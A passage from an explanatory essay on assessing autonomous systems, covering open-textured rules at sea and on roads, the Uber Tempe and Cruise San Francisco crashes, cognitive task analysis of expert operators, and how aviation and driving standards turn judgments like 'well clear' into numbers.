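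The obvious remedy is to write down the reasons for a rule, but explanations have no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to how the drug binds chemically to bone. A reason is probably detailed enough for a reviewer once it shows when the rule should not apply, and "it stains the teeth" does that without any chemistry. A recorded reason isn't evidence that the rule is correct. Looking back in 1993, Clancey described such explanations as rationales made up after the fact, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule.

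### The ordinary practice of seamen

MYCIN's developers could have recorded more of their judgment than they did, but some judgments can't be written down in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the *open texture* of rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that such doubts are bound to arise because rule makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want in cases they never imagined. Nobody has weighed the child's pleasure against the quiet of the park until the toy car turns up, and then somebody has to choose, because reading the rule more closely won't settle the question.

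Engineers can address unforeseen facts by adding sensors, collecting data and writing more branches. But none of these steps settles an aim that nobody has decided.

The 1972 international collision regulations at sea mix exact rules with open ones. A ship is overtaking if it approaches another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the line across that ship's middle, which a computer can check. The open rules include requirements to keep a "safe speed" and to act "in ample time". Rule 2 is even more open. Its first part makes owners, masters and crews answerable for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by special circumstances. Its second part requires them to allow for dangers and special circumstances that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

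A crew can follow every steering rule and still be at fault, and occasionally has to break one. Suppose a motor ship in open water has two others crossing its path at once. The rules require it to keep out of the way of the ship on its right. They also require it, at least at first, to hold its course and speed for the ship on its left, which is supposed to avoid it. Any turn or change of speed to avoid the ship on the right therefore breaks its duty to the ship on the left. The rules for pairs of ships don't settle what to do, so a mariner would consider how much room there is, how the other two ships are behaving and which of them can maneuver, and would try to act before the conflict became acute.

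Rule 2 allows a departure from the rules only to avoid immediate danger, but it defines part of a mariner's duty by what competent mariners do. English Admiralty judges can call on experienced mariners to advise them on this after a collision. The designer of an autonomous ship has to decide what competent mariners would do before the ship sails, and that decision applies to every voyage.

### Turning traffic rules into logic

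Researchers have turned selected parts of traffic law into formal specifications that software can check, although Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this could not be done for written standards.

In *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, Krasowski and Althoff (2021) translated the rules for preventing collisions between two power-driven vessels into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Such a rule might require a ship to turn clearly within a set time whenever another ship is crossing from its right and a collision threatens. They had to supply parameters for words that the regulations leave open. They tested their version on recorded traffic of more than 1,200 vessels in three coastal areas of the United States. Their work is limited to pairs of vessels, so it doesn't cover the three-ship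 conflict, where a mariner would fall back on Rule 2.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) did similar work for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, and checked the formal rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. The traffic code alone was not precise enough, so they also drew on an international convention and on court decisions. German law forbids a driver with traffic behind from braking hard without a compelling reason. The formal version accepts only that the vehicle ahead is too close or is braking hard itself, so a mattress in the road does not count as a reason.

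An engineer could add the mattress to the list of compelling reasons, then a deer, then a child. Each addition helps, and on a motorway a fairly short list may cover almost everything. But somebody has to think of each item, and a final entry for "any other compelling reason" leaves the judgment to whatever detects such reasons. The translations are still useful to a reviewer, because every parameter and exception the researchers had to invent marks a point that the law had left to the driver's judgment.

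It is also difficult to check afterwards whether a system had a good reason for breaking a rule. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because this seems the only way to avoid an accident. A record of speeds would look the same for both. The reviewer needs to know what the software had inferred and what the law allows. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law at the time did not permit speeding even to save a life.

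### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel. It hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk, and she died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed as the car approached her.

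| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
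| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software did not combine the detections into a path. It predicted an object's movement from its recent track and from a goal typical of its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the track. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. As a result, it kept restarting its prediction as she walked steadily across the road. In principle, the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, and the NTSB's explanation is that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

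The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard and calculate another path, and gave the operator time to take over, although no alert told her to. The software would then brake, up to a fixed limit, if that could prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently, as it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

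A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows what the delay cost. The car was about 22 meters from the point of impact when it began and covered about 19 of them before it ended. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 meters per second squared. Suppose that it had braked fully from 43 mph (19.3 meters per second) and that the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, which would have left about 16.5 meters. Then

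v² = 19.3² − 2 × 9 × 16.5 ≈ 75,

which gives an impact speed of 8.7 meters per second, or about 19 mph. A correct prediction would have helped even more. At 2.6 seconds the car was nearly 50 meters away, and Uber's own braking limits allowed a stop in about 42.

The crash illustrates most of the items on the list. The software had no proper branch for a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The order of questions mattered, because the software classified the object before predicting its path, and each change of classification erased the evidence of where the object was going. By default, it treated an "unknown" object as not moving. The delay gave a smooth ride and few false alarms priority over an early response to a real hazard. The braking limit was a rule that any driver would break to avoid killing someone. The decision to start is also relevant, because Uber sent a system with known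 limitations onto public roads and switched off Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensor performance, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The design relied on the operator to watch the road. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to do so because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

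### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped within two seconds. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. These figures come from an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent and filed with a California regulator.

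After a collision, the car's software chose between an emergency stop and its fallback, pulling over to the side of the road, partly according to which side of the car had been hit. Just before impact, the woman was so low and close that the relevant sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the procedure would have let it stay, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The software was therefore wrong about two conditions, whether this was a side impact and whether the car was already in an acceptable place to stop, and the car moved off. It stopped only because the woman's body was making its wheels turn at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault.

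The procedure cautiously treated any unidentified object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it made no difference that the software had lost track of what the car had hit. In effect, the car treated the collision as one with a person and drove on anyway. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have known that there had been an impact "and would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

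The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term suggests more safety than its definition requires, which is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The side of the road is usually safer than a traffic lane for a car with a flat battery, but any movement is dangerous when somebody is underneath the car, and the procedure had no branch for that. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. It should have got help before it acted. Koopman thinks that a brief wait would have been justified even if it blocked traffic. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged the design, though he has no direct evidence of this. If he is right, public complaints had influenced the ranking of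 the car's goals.

Setting off again after a crash is a new journey, so the decision to start applies here too, on a smaller scale. A driver would get out and look before setting off again.

### Would anyone have asked beforehand?

Once people know how something ended, they tend to think it was predictable. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A reviewer who finds a missing branch in a decision tree after reading the crash report also knows the outcome, so the omission may seem more obvious than it was beforehand.

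The developers also had reasons for confidence. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, for a total of more than half a million miles. The city had recorded no pedestrian injuries on that stretch in ten years, and a one-day count after the crash found only 66 pedestrians. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before its first pedestrian injury. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

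A fair test is whether a reviewer could have asked the question with the information available at the time, without imagining the particular crash. In Tempe, a reviewer clearly could have. Four signs on the central strip told pedestrians not to cross, and cities don't usually put up such signs where nobody crosses. The strip also had brick paving that looked like a path. Uber's software had some provision for people crossing away from crosswalks, so someone had considered the possibility, and the Volvo came from the factory with a system for detecting pedestrians. Uber also said that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). That is weaker evidence, because the engineers who revised the software knew which case it had to pass.

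The San Francisco crash should be considered in two parts, and hindsight probably does exaggerate how predictable the first was. Exponent calculated that to avoid the woman completely, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, about when she landed in its lane, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Koopman replies that fast reactions are supposed to be an advantage of computers. He also notes that nearly five seconds before impact, the software's predictions for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with the two colliding. The software had only checked whether either of them would get in the car's way. A reviewer considering situations with no branch might have asked "What if two other road users hit each other?", but that would have been one of a great many questions.

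The dragging is different because it didn't depend on the Nissan. Any car that hits a pedestrian can end up on top of them. Reading the fallback and asking when pulling over would be dangerous leads to the question of what happens if someone is under the car.

Two crashes that fit the list don't show that the list would have prevented them. Both are known because something went wrong, and almost any failure can fit under one of seven broad headings. The crashes also don't show how many harmless omissions a reviewer would have raised along with the fatal one, or whether a company under pressure to launch would have acted on the right one. To test the list, researchers could give it to some reviewers and not others, have them all review mission models from systems whose later record they don't know, and compare what they flag with what happened. Companies can also keep a dated record of the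 questions reviewers raised before approval and the answers they got, so that after an accident investigators can see whether anyone had asked about its cause.

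## Drawing out the judgment of qualified operators

A reviewer with good questions still needs someone who can answer them. The best source is usually a person who does the job, such as a coxswain who has searched for people in the water. But when experienced people explain their work, they leave out a great deal without noticing.

### What surgeons left out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured these omissions for a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. Three experts at the University of Southern California taught the procedure on video. The researchers compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps they had compiled after structured interviews with three other surgeons.

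On average, the teachers omitted 14 of the 27 actions, 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They explained how to carry out only 3.6 of the actions. An engineer who wrote a mission model from one of these lessons would capture about half of the actions but only about a quarter of the decisions.

The same three experts then took part in structured interviews. They recalled 20 of the 46 steps on their own. Prompting from the interviewer raised the total to 31, but about a third of the steps were still missing.

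This was a small study of one procedure. The list came from surgeons, so it can't include a step that all of them forgot, and surgeons may omit more than the study found. But some steps on the list may be matters of preference that a good surgeon could skip.

Interviewing several people can narrow the remaining gap. If three surgeons each missed 15 of the 46 steps independently, together they would miss only one or two. Surgeons who trained together probably forget many of the same steps, so it helps to choose people from different backgrounds.

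### How fire commanders decide

Operators may not mention a decision because they don't remember making one. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents chosen because they were unusual or hard to command. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently.

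At 127 of these decision points, or 81 percent, the officer recognized a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do without considering an alternative. At 11, the officer had to work out a new course of action. Officers compared options at only 18 points according to the study's tables, or 16 according to its discussion. They estimated that more than three-quarters of the decisions took less than a minute.

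The interviewers expected to hear about difficult choices. They asked first about rules and deliberate comparisons, and looked for other explanations only when the officers couldn't describe any, so their questions did not favor the result. But the officers often couldn't name an alternative. The interviewers then asked what a novice might have done, or suggested something themselves, so the total of 156 depends partly on the researchers' imagination. They also did not formally measure whether different people would classify the decisions the same way. The exact percentage is therefore less trustworthy than the broad finding.

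Quick recognition seems to depend on having seen something similar before. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local officers had dealt with. Officers compared options at 8 of that fire's 22 decision points, often in groups, but at only 10 of the 134 points in the other incidents.

In one house fire, an officer led his crew inside and sprayed water at what looked like the source. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house became intensely hot and very quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he was reacting to a combination of heat, quiet and ineffective water that didn't fit an ordinary fire.

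If an interviewer had asked this officer why he preferred leaving to staying, he might have had no answer, or made one up. Asking what he had noticed and expected brings out three cues that other people can look for. A mission model could easily include the rule "leave if the floor is about to collapse", but the rule is useless without a way to recognize when it applies.

### Choosing operators and incidents

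Interviewers should read the manuals before they take up an expert's time. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, recalls a study of people who interpret aerial photographs, in which it would have been pointless to ask them "What is limestone?" But manuals have gaps. A weather forecaster told researchers that she judged fog by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected no takeoffs until after lunch. An official procedure would be unlikely to include this valuable rule.

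Rank is a poor guide to which operators to interview. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, warn that organizations tend to equate expertise with seniority, and that the best people may be too busy or may dislike talking about their work. Hoffman suggests combining career history, measured performance and colleagues' opinions. He distinguishes a journeyman, who works reliably without supervision, from an expert, who can also handle rare and difficult cases.

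An assessor probably needs the judgment of both experts and ordinary licence holders. Experts know more about unusual situations, but the person on duty when an autonomous system needs help may be an ordinary licence holder. If only the experts would notice a danger, the assessor shouldn't assume that everyone with a licence would.

The incidents should involve important decisions that the operator found challenging to make. A mission that the operator refused to start is also worth asking about. The refusal may not appear in any accident report, but it can reveal conditions that belong before the first box in the diagram.

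### Breaking the job into parts

*Hierarchical task analysis*, which dates from the 1960s, is a good way to begin because it covers the whole job, including routine steps that wouldn't come up in operators' stories. Annett's *Hierarchical Task Analysis* describes the method's basic unit, an operation, as having a goal, an input that starts it, an action that achieves the goal and feedback that ends it.

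The *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart* (Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty, 2013) sets out the procedure as a loop. The analyst states the overall goal, lists the operations beneath it and writes a plan for when to do each one. The analyst checks whether this breakdown is adequate and revises it if not, then decides for each operation in turn whether to divide it further.

For Sailor Overboard, the Naval Postgraduate School's rescue mission, the overall goal might be "help recover the sailor". The operations could include traveling to the last known position, searching, tracking the sailor and guiding the rescuers. The plan might be to search if nobody is visible on arrival and to start tracking once the sailor is located. Asking what feedback ends the search shows that the condition "sailor located" needs explaining.

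The analyst also has to know when to stop dividing the task. Usability BoK, a reference site for designers, gives a rule that multiplies the probability of poor performance by the loss it causes. In an invented example, a rescuer mistakes another object for the sailor in 1 search out of 50, and each mistake wastes 20 minutes, so the expected loss is 0.4 minutes per search. A position report fails 1 time in 10 but takes only a minute to repeat, so its expected loss is 0.1 minutes. The analyst should therefore look more closely at the sighting, even though the report fails more often.

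Hierarchical task analysis is slow, as *The development and testing of a semi-automated Hierarchical Task Analysis process* acknowledges, and the analyst has to revise the plans and numbering whenever a task moves. Hoffman's guide estimates that a related method, which maps an operator's goals and the information those goals require, often takes 3 to 10 interview sessions of up to two hours each. Hierarchical task analysis also describes existing work, so it can't by itself show how someone would supervise a machine that doesn't exist yet.

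### Going through one incident four times

The *critical decision method* examines fewer situations in much more detail. It grew out of the firefighter interviews and suits events that are rare or hard to observe, provided that people who experienced them are available. Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit*, describe four passes through a single incident:

1. The operator chooses a challenging incident with the interviewer and tells the story from beginning to end.
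2. Together they build a timeline and mark each point at which the operator's understanding changed or the operator made a decision or took an important action.
3. The interviewer returns to each point and asks about cues, sources of information, goals and priorities.
4. The interviewer changes the circumstances, for example by asking what would have happened if the radio had failed.

Dominguez and colleagues recommend a break after the timeline so the interviewer can tidy it and choose questions for the third pass. The passes can also take place in two sessions.

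A commander in the firefighter study had sent a hose crew into a burning house to attack the source of the fire, which sounds like standard procedure. The interviewer asked whether it might have been faster to go around the back and spray through a window. The commander said that would have driven the fire further into the house, but that spraying through the window might still be right if the house was empty or not worth saving, or if the fire threatened the buildings next door. He mentioned these three exceptions only after the interviewer suggested a different action.

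An interview takes 90 minutes to two hours or more, but most of the time goes into transcribing and coding it. Transcription can take four to six hours for each hour of recording, and Klein and colleagues needed three to seven hours to code each incident. Six two-hour interviews about one incident each could therefore take 48 to 72 hours to transcribe and another 18 to 42 hours to code. Detailed notes can replace a full transcript, especially if one interviewer asks the questions while another takes notes.

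### An invented interview about "sailor located"

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) defines the search goal in the school's command language as looking for "lost or unlocated objects or persons". The definition does not cover what counts as a find.

Suppose an interviewer asks a rescue boat's coxswain about a search at dusk. Everything in the table is made up to show the sort of detail the third and fourth passes could produce.

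| Subject | The coxswain's account | What "sailor located" leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Something orange kept appearing between waves. It sat low and drifted slowly, whereas an empty lifejacket would have blown downwind. | Movement over several sightings can matter more than a single clear view. |
| Doubts | It didn't wave or answer a shout. It could have been a boat's fender or an unconscious person. | A lack of response doesn't rule out a person. |
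| Alternatives | One crew member kept pointing at it as the boat approached. The coxswain reported a possible sighting, and a second boat continued the search. | There is a useful answer between "yes" and "no". |
| A beginner's mistake | A new coxswain might call off the search at once, then lose sight of the object while turning the boat. | Rescuers need a position they can follow as well as a sighting. |
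| What if two sailors were missing? | The coxswain would have stayed with the first sailor and asked the other boat to keep looking for the second. | The condition assumes that only one person is missing. |

If the robot can answer only "yes" or "no", it could fail in two ways. It might follow a fender while the sailor drifts away, or keep searching for something more convincing and leave an unconscious sailor behind. An assessor could suggest a third outcome, "possible sighting", in which the robot stays near the object and sends a picture to the ship. If there is only one robot, it can't search elsewhere while it waits for a reply, so the designers would have to decide how long it should wait.

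The assumption register should include the belief that only one person is missing. It should also include the belief that an orange object riding low in the water is probably a person, until someone has tested this with lifejackets and dummies in different winds. The coxswain's account is a reason to run that test but can't replace its results.

### Who could do, support or check each step?

The coxswain had a crew member to point at the object and a second boat to continue the search, but the robot may have neither. *Interdependence analysis* helps designers find such losses of support and decide who should make up for them. *Coactive Design* (Johnson and colleagues, 2014) developed the method for teams of people and robots. It is most useful after a task analysis, while designers can still change the machine, its displays or the crew's duties.

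The analyst lists the subtasks and the abilities that each requires, such as sensing, interpretation or lifting. The analyst then considers different team arrangements, each with a different member doing the work, and rates every member by color. For the member doing a task, green means fully able, yellow means less than perfectly reliable, orange means too limited to do it without help, and red means unable. For a supporting member, green means that help would improve efficiency, yellow means that help would improve reliability, orange means that the task requires help, and red means that the member cannot help.

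The following invented example considers one arrangement, with the robot searching and the ship's crew supporting it.

| Subtask | Robot | Ship's crew | What their cooperation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice an object | Yellow | Yellow: a lookout may see it from higher up | The crew can send the robot a bearing. |
| Decide whether it is the sailor | Yellow | Yellow: an operator can examine the picture | The robot sends the picture and waits nearby for an answer. |
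| Keep track of its position | Yellow | Yellow: a lookout can keep watching it | The robot warns the crew if it loses the object. |
| Know how many people are missing | Red | Orange: someone must count the crew | The ship sends the number and any correction. |

The last column reflects three requirements that Johnson and colleagues call observability, predictability and directability. Team members need to see relevant information, know what the others are likely to do and be able to influence them. In their example, a robot can't always tell whether an obstacle is passable, so it has to send its operator a picture, ask before proceeding and act on the answer. An assessor should also check what happens when no answer arrives. In the original system, by the robotics researcher Terrence Fong, the robot then decided for itself.

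Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest in which teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a delayed connection. Their team placed first of the 26 that qualified, with a score of 52 to the runner-up's 39. This result doesn't isolate the method's effect, because the teams also differed in their software and operators. An assessor can learn more from the team's use of a backup control. In the five runs of a task with a hose, the operator gave 99 percent of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1 percent required control of individual joints, and without that control the team would have failed three of the runs. Designers could easily have dropped it as unnecessary because it was so rarely used.

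The main drawback of the method is the work of keeping the table current. A new camera or display can change several ratings, and a person who takes on one duty may no longer have time for another. The ratings also need evidence, since a designer can color a box green without testing anything.

### Comparing the answers and checking them

The analyst can now compare the operator's timeline with the mission model. Each decision point should match a condition, a default or a named person's duty in the model. If it doesn't, the analyst should ask whether the designers left it out deliberately. The analyst can also look for conditions in the model that no operator mentioned, since these may be unnecessary or so routine that nobody thought to mention them.

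Watching people work can settle some of these questions. Hoffman's guide recommends observing real or simulated operations and tracing every action back to the analysis. If an operator looks at an instrument that the analysis doesn't include, the observer should ask why. Observation doesn't always reveal the purpose of an action, since someone checking a radar screen could be forming a first impression or testing an earlier one.

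Other operators, preferably ones who did not take part in the interviews, should then review the result. They should answer separately so that the most talkative person doesn't dominate. Hoffman suggests showing each person two plausible but deliberately incorrect diagrams, asking which is closer and inviting corrections. Asking whether a single diagram is right may not be enough, because people often try to please an interviewer and give what Hoffman calls "just-so stories". For "sailor located", one diagram could let any orange object end the search, while the other could require the sailor to wave. If several coxswains independently add a "possible sighting", the assessor has better evidence that the finding from the original interview is real.

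Current operators may never have worked with the planned machine, so Dominguez and colleagues include an interview of 90 minutes to two hours in which the interviewer first describes the future system and then asks how people would work with it. The answers are partly guesses, so they need to be tested in a simulator before anyone relies on them.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell, and called this *tacit knowledge*. In one example from the firefighter study, a commander at a burning plastics factory walked onto the roof and noticed that it felt spongy, a sign that the fire was probably directly below. He ordered his crew off. Klein and colleagues write that the feeling cannot be described, and that people learn to recognize it by walking on both solid and spongy roofs.

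This seriously limits what engineers can learn from an interview to build into a machine, but they still learn that the firmness of the roof matters and that someone had to walk on it to find out. They can look for a measurement that distinguishes solid roofs from dangerous ones, or ask experienced officers to sort examples and test whether software can match them. If neither works, the judgment has to stay with a person who can get the same information, and even an experienced remote operator can't feel the roof through a camera.

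### Memory, disagreement and mistakes

Operators can also remember events wrongly. About a third of the incidents the firefighters described were less than three months old, but four had happened more than five years earlier. Retelling the story and building a timeline can expose contradictions, and recordings or radio logs can correct some of them. Klein and colleagues treated the officers' accounts of their own thinking as a source of hypotheses rather than a direct record of it, and assessors should do the same.

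Simulation helps because the interviewer knows what happened and can ask about it while it is fresh. It also allows direct comparison between people. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes a study in which 102 anesthesiologists worked through simulated emergencies and were then interviewed about their decisions. Such interviews usually involve far fewer people. However, a simulator can omit the smell, sound or movement that an operator relies on in real life.

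When experts differ, the analyst shouldn't automatically side with the majority. One coxswain may have worked mainly in cold water and another in a busy harbor, so both could be right about different conditions. Hoffman's guide advises keeping a goal or piece of information that only some experts use. Experts may also disagree more often than they say, since Klein and MacGregor note that they may be unwilling to contradict one another for professional reasons. Interviewing them separately about the same case makes disagreement easier to see. If good operators still disagree after discussing the circumstances, the analyst shouldn't present the matter in the mission model as a settled yes-or-no question.

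Even an expert can miss a better option. In another incident, a fire commander had to rescue a semiconscious woman hanging from a sign support on a highway overpass. In less than a minute he rejected two standard devices because of how they would attach to her, then chose a ladder belt. Firefighters wear these belts over thick coats, so it was too large for her. She slipped out and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope.

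Tests the next day confirmed his reason for rejecting one of the devices, so his account contained both a sound judgment and an error. His years of experience did not show which was which. An assessor should therefore ask operators what they would do differently now, compare their choices with what happened, and test the important ones before copying them into a machine.

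## Replacing a word of judgment with a number

Even a carefully tested account of what experts do usually has to be expressed in numbers before a machine can use it. Rules for skilled people contain words such as "safe", "careful" and "well clear", and standards committees have spent years turning some of these into seconds, feet and rates of braking. The numbers are much easier to test, but their origin isn't always clear.

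Some of these numbers are measured, such as how long trained drivers take to brake, and others are negotiated, like most speed limits. Many are a mixture, because researchers measure how thousands of people behave and a committee then decides which of those people to take as the standard. A reviewer can often tell the difference by asking what would make somebody change the number. New data would change a measured number, while a different view of acceptable risk or a cheaper sensor would change a negotiated one. A test can show that a measured number is wrong, but somebody with the authority to do so has to accept a negotiated one.

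### Staying well clear

Pilots must see other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them. According to Rorie, Monk and colleagues in *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, they do this by looking out of the window and applying a "subjective judgment of safe separation". A pilot might give a circling glider plenty of room but pass closer to an airliner on a steady course. A drone has no pilot on board to make that judgment, so its designers need to know what distance the sensors and software should keep.

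*Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation* (Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes, 2011), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, proposed treating "well clear" as the point where the risk of collision first becomes unacceptable. Researchers can estimate that risk by simulating many encounters and counting how often aircraft that cross a given boundary go on to collide. But somebody still has to decide how much risk is unacceptable, so the proposal moves the judgment from "well clear" to "unacceptable".

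A research panel that the US Defense Department had set up in 2011 recommended a boundary in 2014. RTCA, which writes American standards for aircraft equipment, used the recommendation in its standard for larger drones. A drone is no longer well clear when three things are true at once:

- The two aircraft are within about 35 seconds of their closest approach.
- They are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
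- Their heights differ by no more than 450 feet.

The 35 seconds needs care. The obvious way to calculate it is to divide the distance by the closing speed, but this works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 50 feet per second, 35 seconds is only 1,750 feet, and a slight turn could use that up very quickly. The standard therefore uses a modified time,

τ = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × closing speed),

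where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and D is 4,000 feet. Once they are closer than D, the time counts as zero. With this formula, the slow overtaker reaches the 35-second limit at about 5,000 feet. Two aircraft closing head-on at 500 feet per second reach it at about 18,400 feet, or three and a half miles.

This definition made proper testing possible. Engineers judge an avoidance system partly by its risk ratio, the probability of a mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. They could not calculate this ratio until they had agreed on the separation the system was supposed to keep. Two laboratories that run the same encounters can now also agree on which ones count as failures.

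A numerical boundary leaves out circumstances a pilot would consider. Aircraft circling an airport before landing routinely fly less than 4,000 feet apart, and their pilots don't regard this as a near miss. Pilots may also disagree about where the boundary lies. In *Well Clear*, Ott (2014) investigated how private and commercial pilots perceive it and whether it shifts when the other aircraft is a drone. If the perceived boundary varies, any single set of numbers will match the judgment of only some pilots.

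The numbers have also changed with the equipment.

| Situation | Time | Horizontal distance | Vertical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger drones, original definition | 35 seconds | 4,000 feet | 450 feet |
| Larger drones with lighter, shorter-range sensors, near aircraft that don't broadcast their position | None | 2,200 feet | 450 feet |
| Small drones | None | 2,000 feet | 250 feet |

Engineers added the 2,200-foot boundary because a small, cheap radar cannot detect aircraft far enough away to protect the original one, and shrinking the boundary was among the simplest remedies. A light aircraft without a transponder, flying level with a drone and 3,000 feet away, is therefore too close under the original definition but well clear under the later one. Lincoln Laboratory's *Low-SWAP Detect and Avoid* (2019) describes testing the candidate boundaries in one million realistic simulated encounters,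 with and without an avoidance system, and judging them on operational suitability as well as safety. The smaller boundary may be safe, since the original may have been larger than necessary. But a sensor's range does not determine how much risk is acceptable, so a reviewer should ask for the estimated collision risk at both distances.

The 2,000-foot boundary for small drones has a similar history. It came from work with the same panel and from simulated encounters between drones and crewed aircraft, according to the *A2 Final Report* (2021) by ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the US aviation regulator. One researcher told the pilots' association AOPA that the team ran millions of simulations and "then we can look at what's an acceptable risk level". Another compared the resulting risk with that of nuclear power plants. AOPA's *Safe separation defined* adds that the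 conclusions about collision risk still needed validation at that point, and that the team had deliberately left out the airspace around airports. The 2,000 feet was therefore partly measured, through the simulations, and partly negotiated, through the choice of an acceptable risk.

The 450-foot figure probably reflects a compromise too. American aircraft cruising under visual flight rules normally fly 500 feet above or below those flying on instruments. A boundary of 500 feet would have classed some of this ordinary traffic as a conflict, and 450 feet just avoids that.

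### The competent and careful driver

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at up to 130 km/h, without the driver's attention. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable, an assessor can ask whether a "competent and careful human driver" would have avoided the crash. The regulation offers two mathematical models of that driver as guidance. If the modelled driver crashes in a simulation, the crash counts as unpreventable, although the regulation notes that an automated system might still avoid it.

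The first model can only brake. When a car in the next lane cuts in, it works as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until the car's center is more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the cars would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds.
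4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 meters per second squared, which is an emergency stop.

The second, called the fuzzy safety model, represents a driver who anticipates danger. It checks whether the two cars' paths are likely to meet, without waiting for the other car to leave the middle of its lane. It then rates the danger from 0 to 1, instead of as a yes or no, and brakes in proportion after 0.75 seconds. It brakes at up to a comfortable 4 meters per second squared, or up to 6 if a crash is close.

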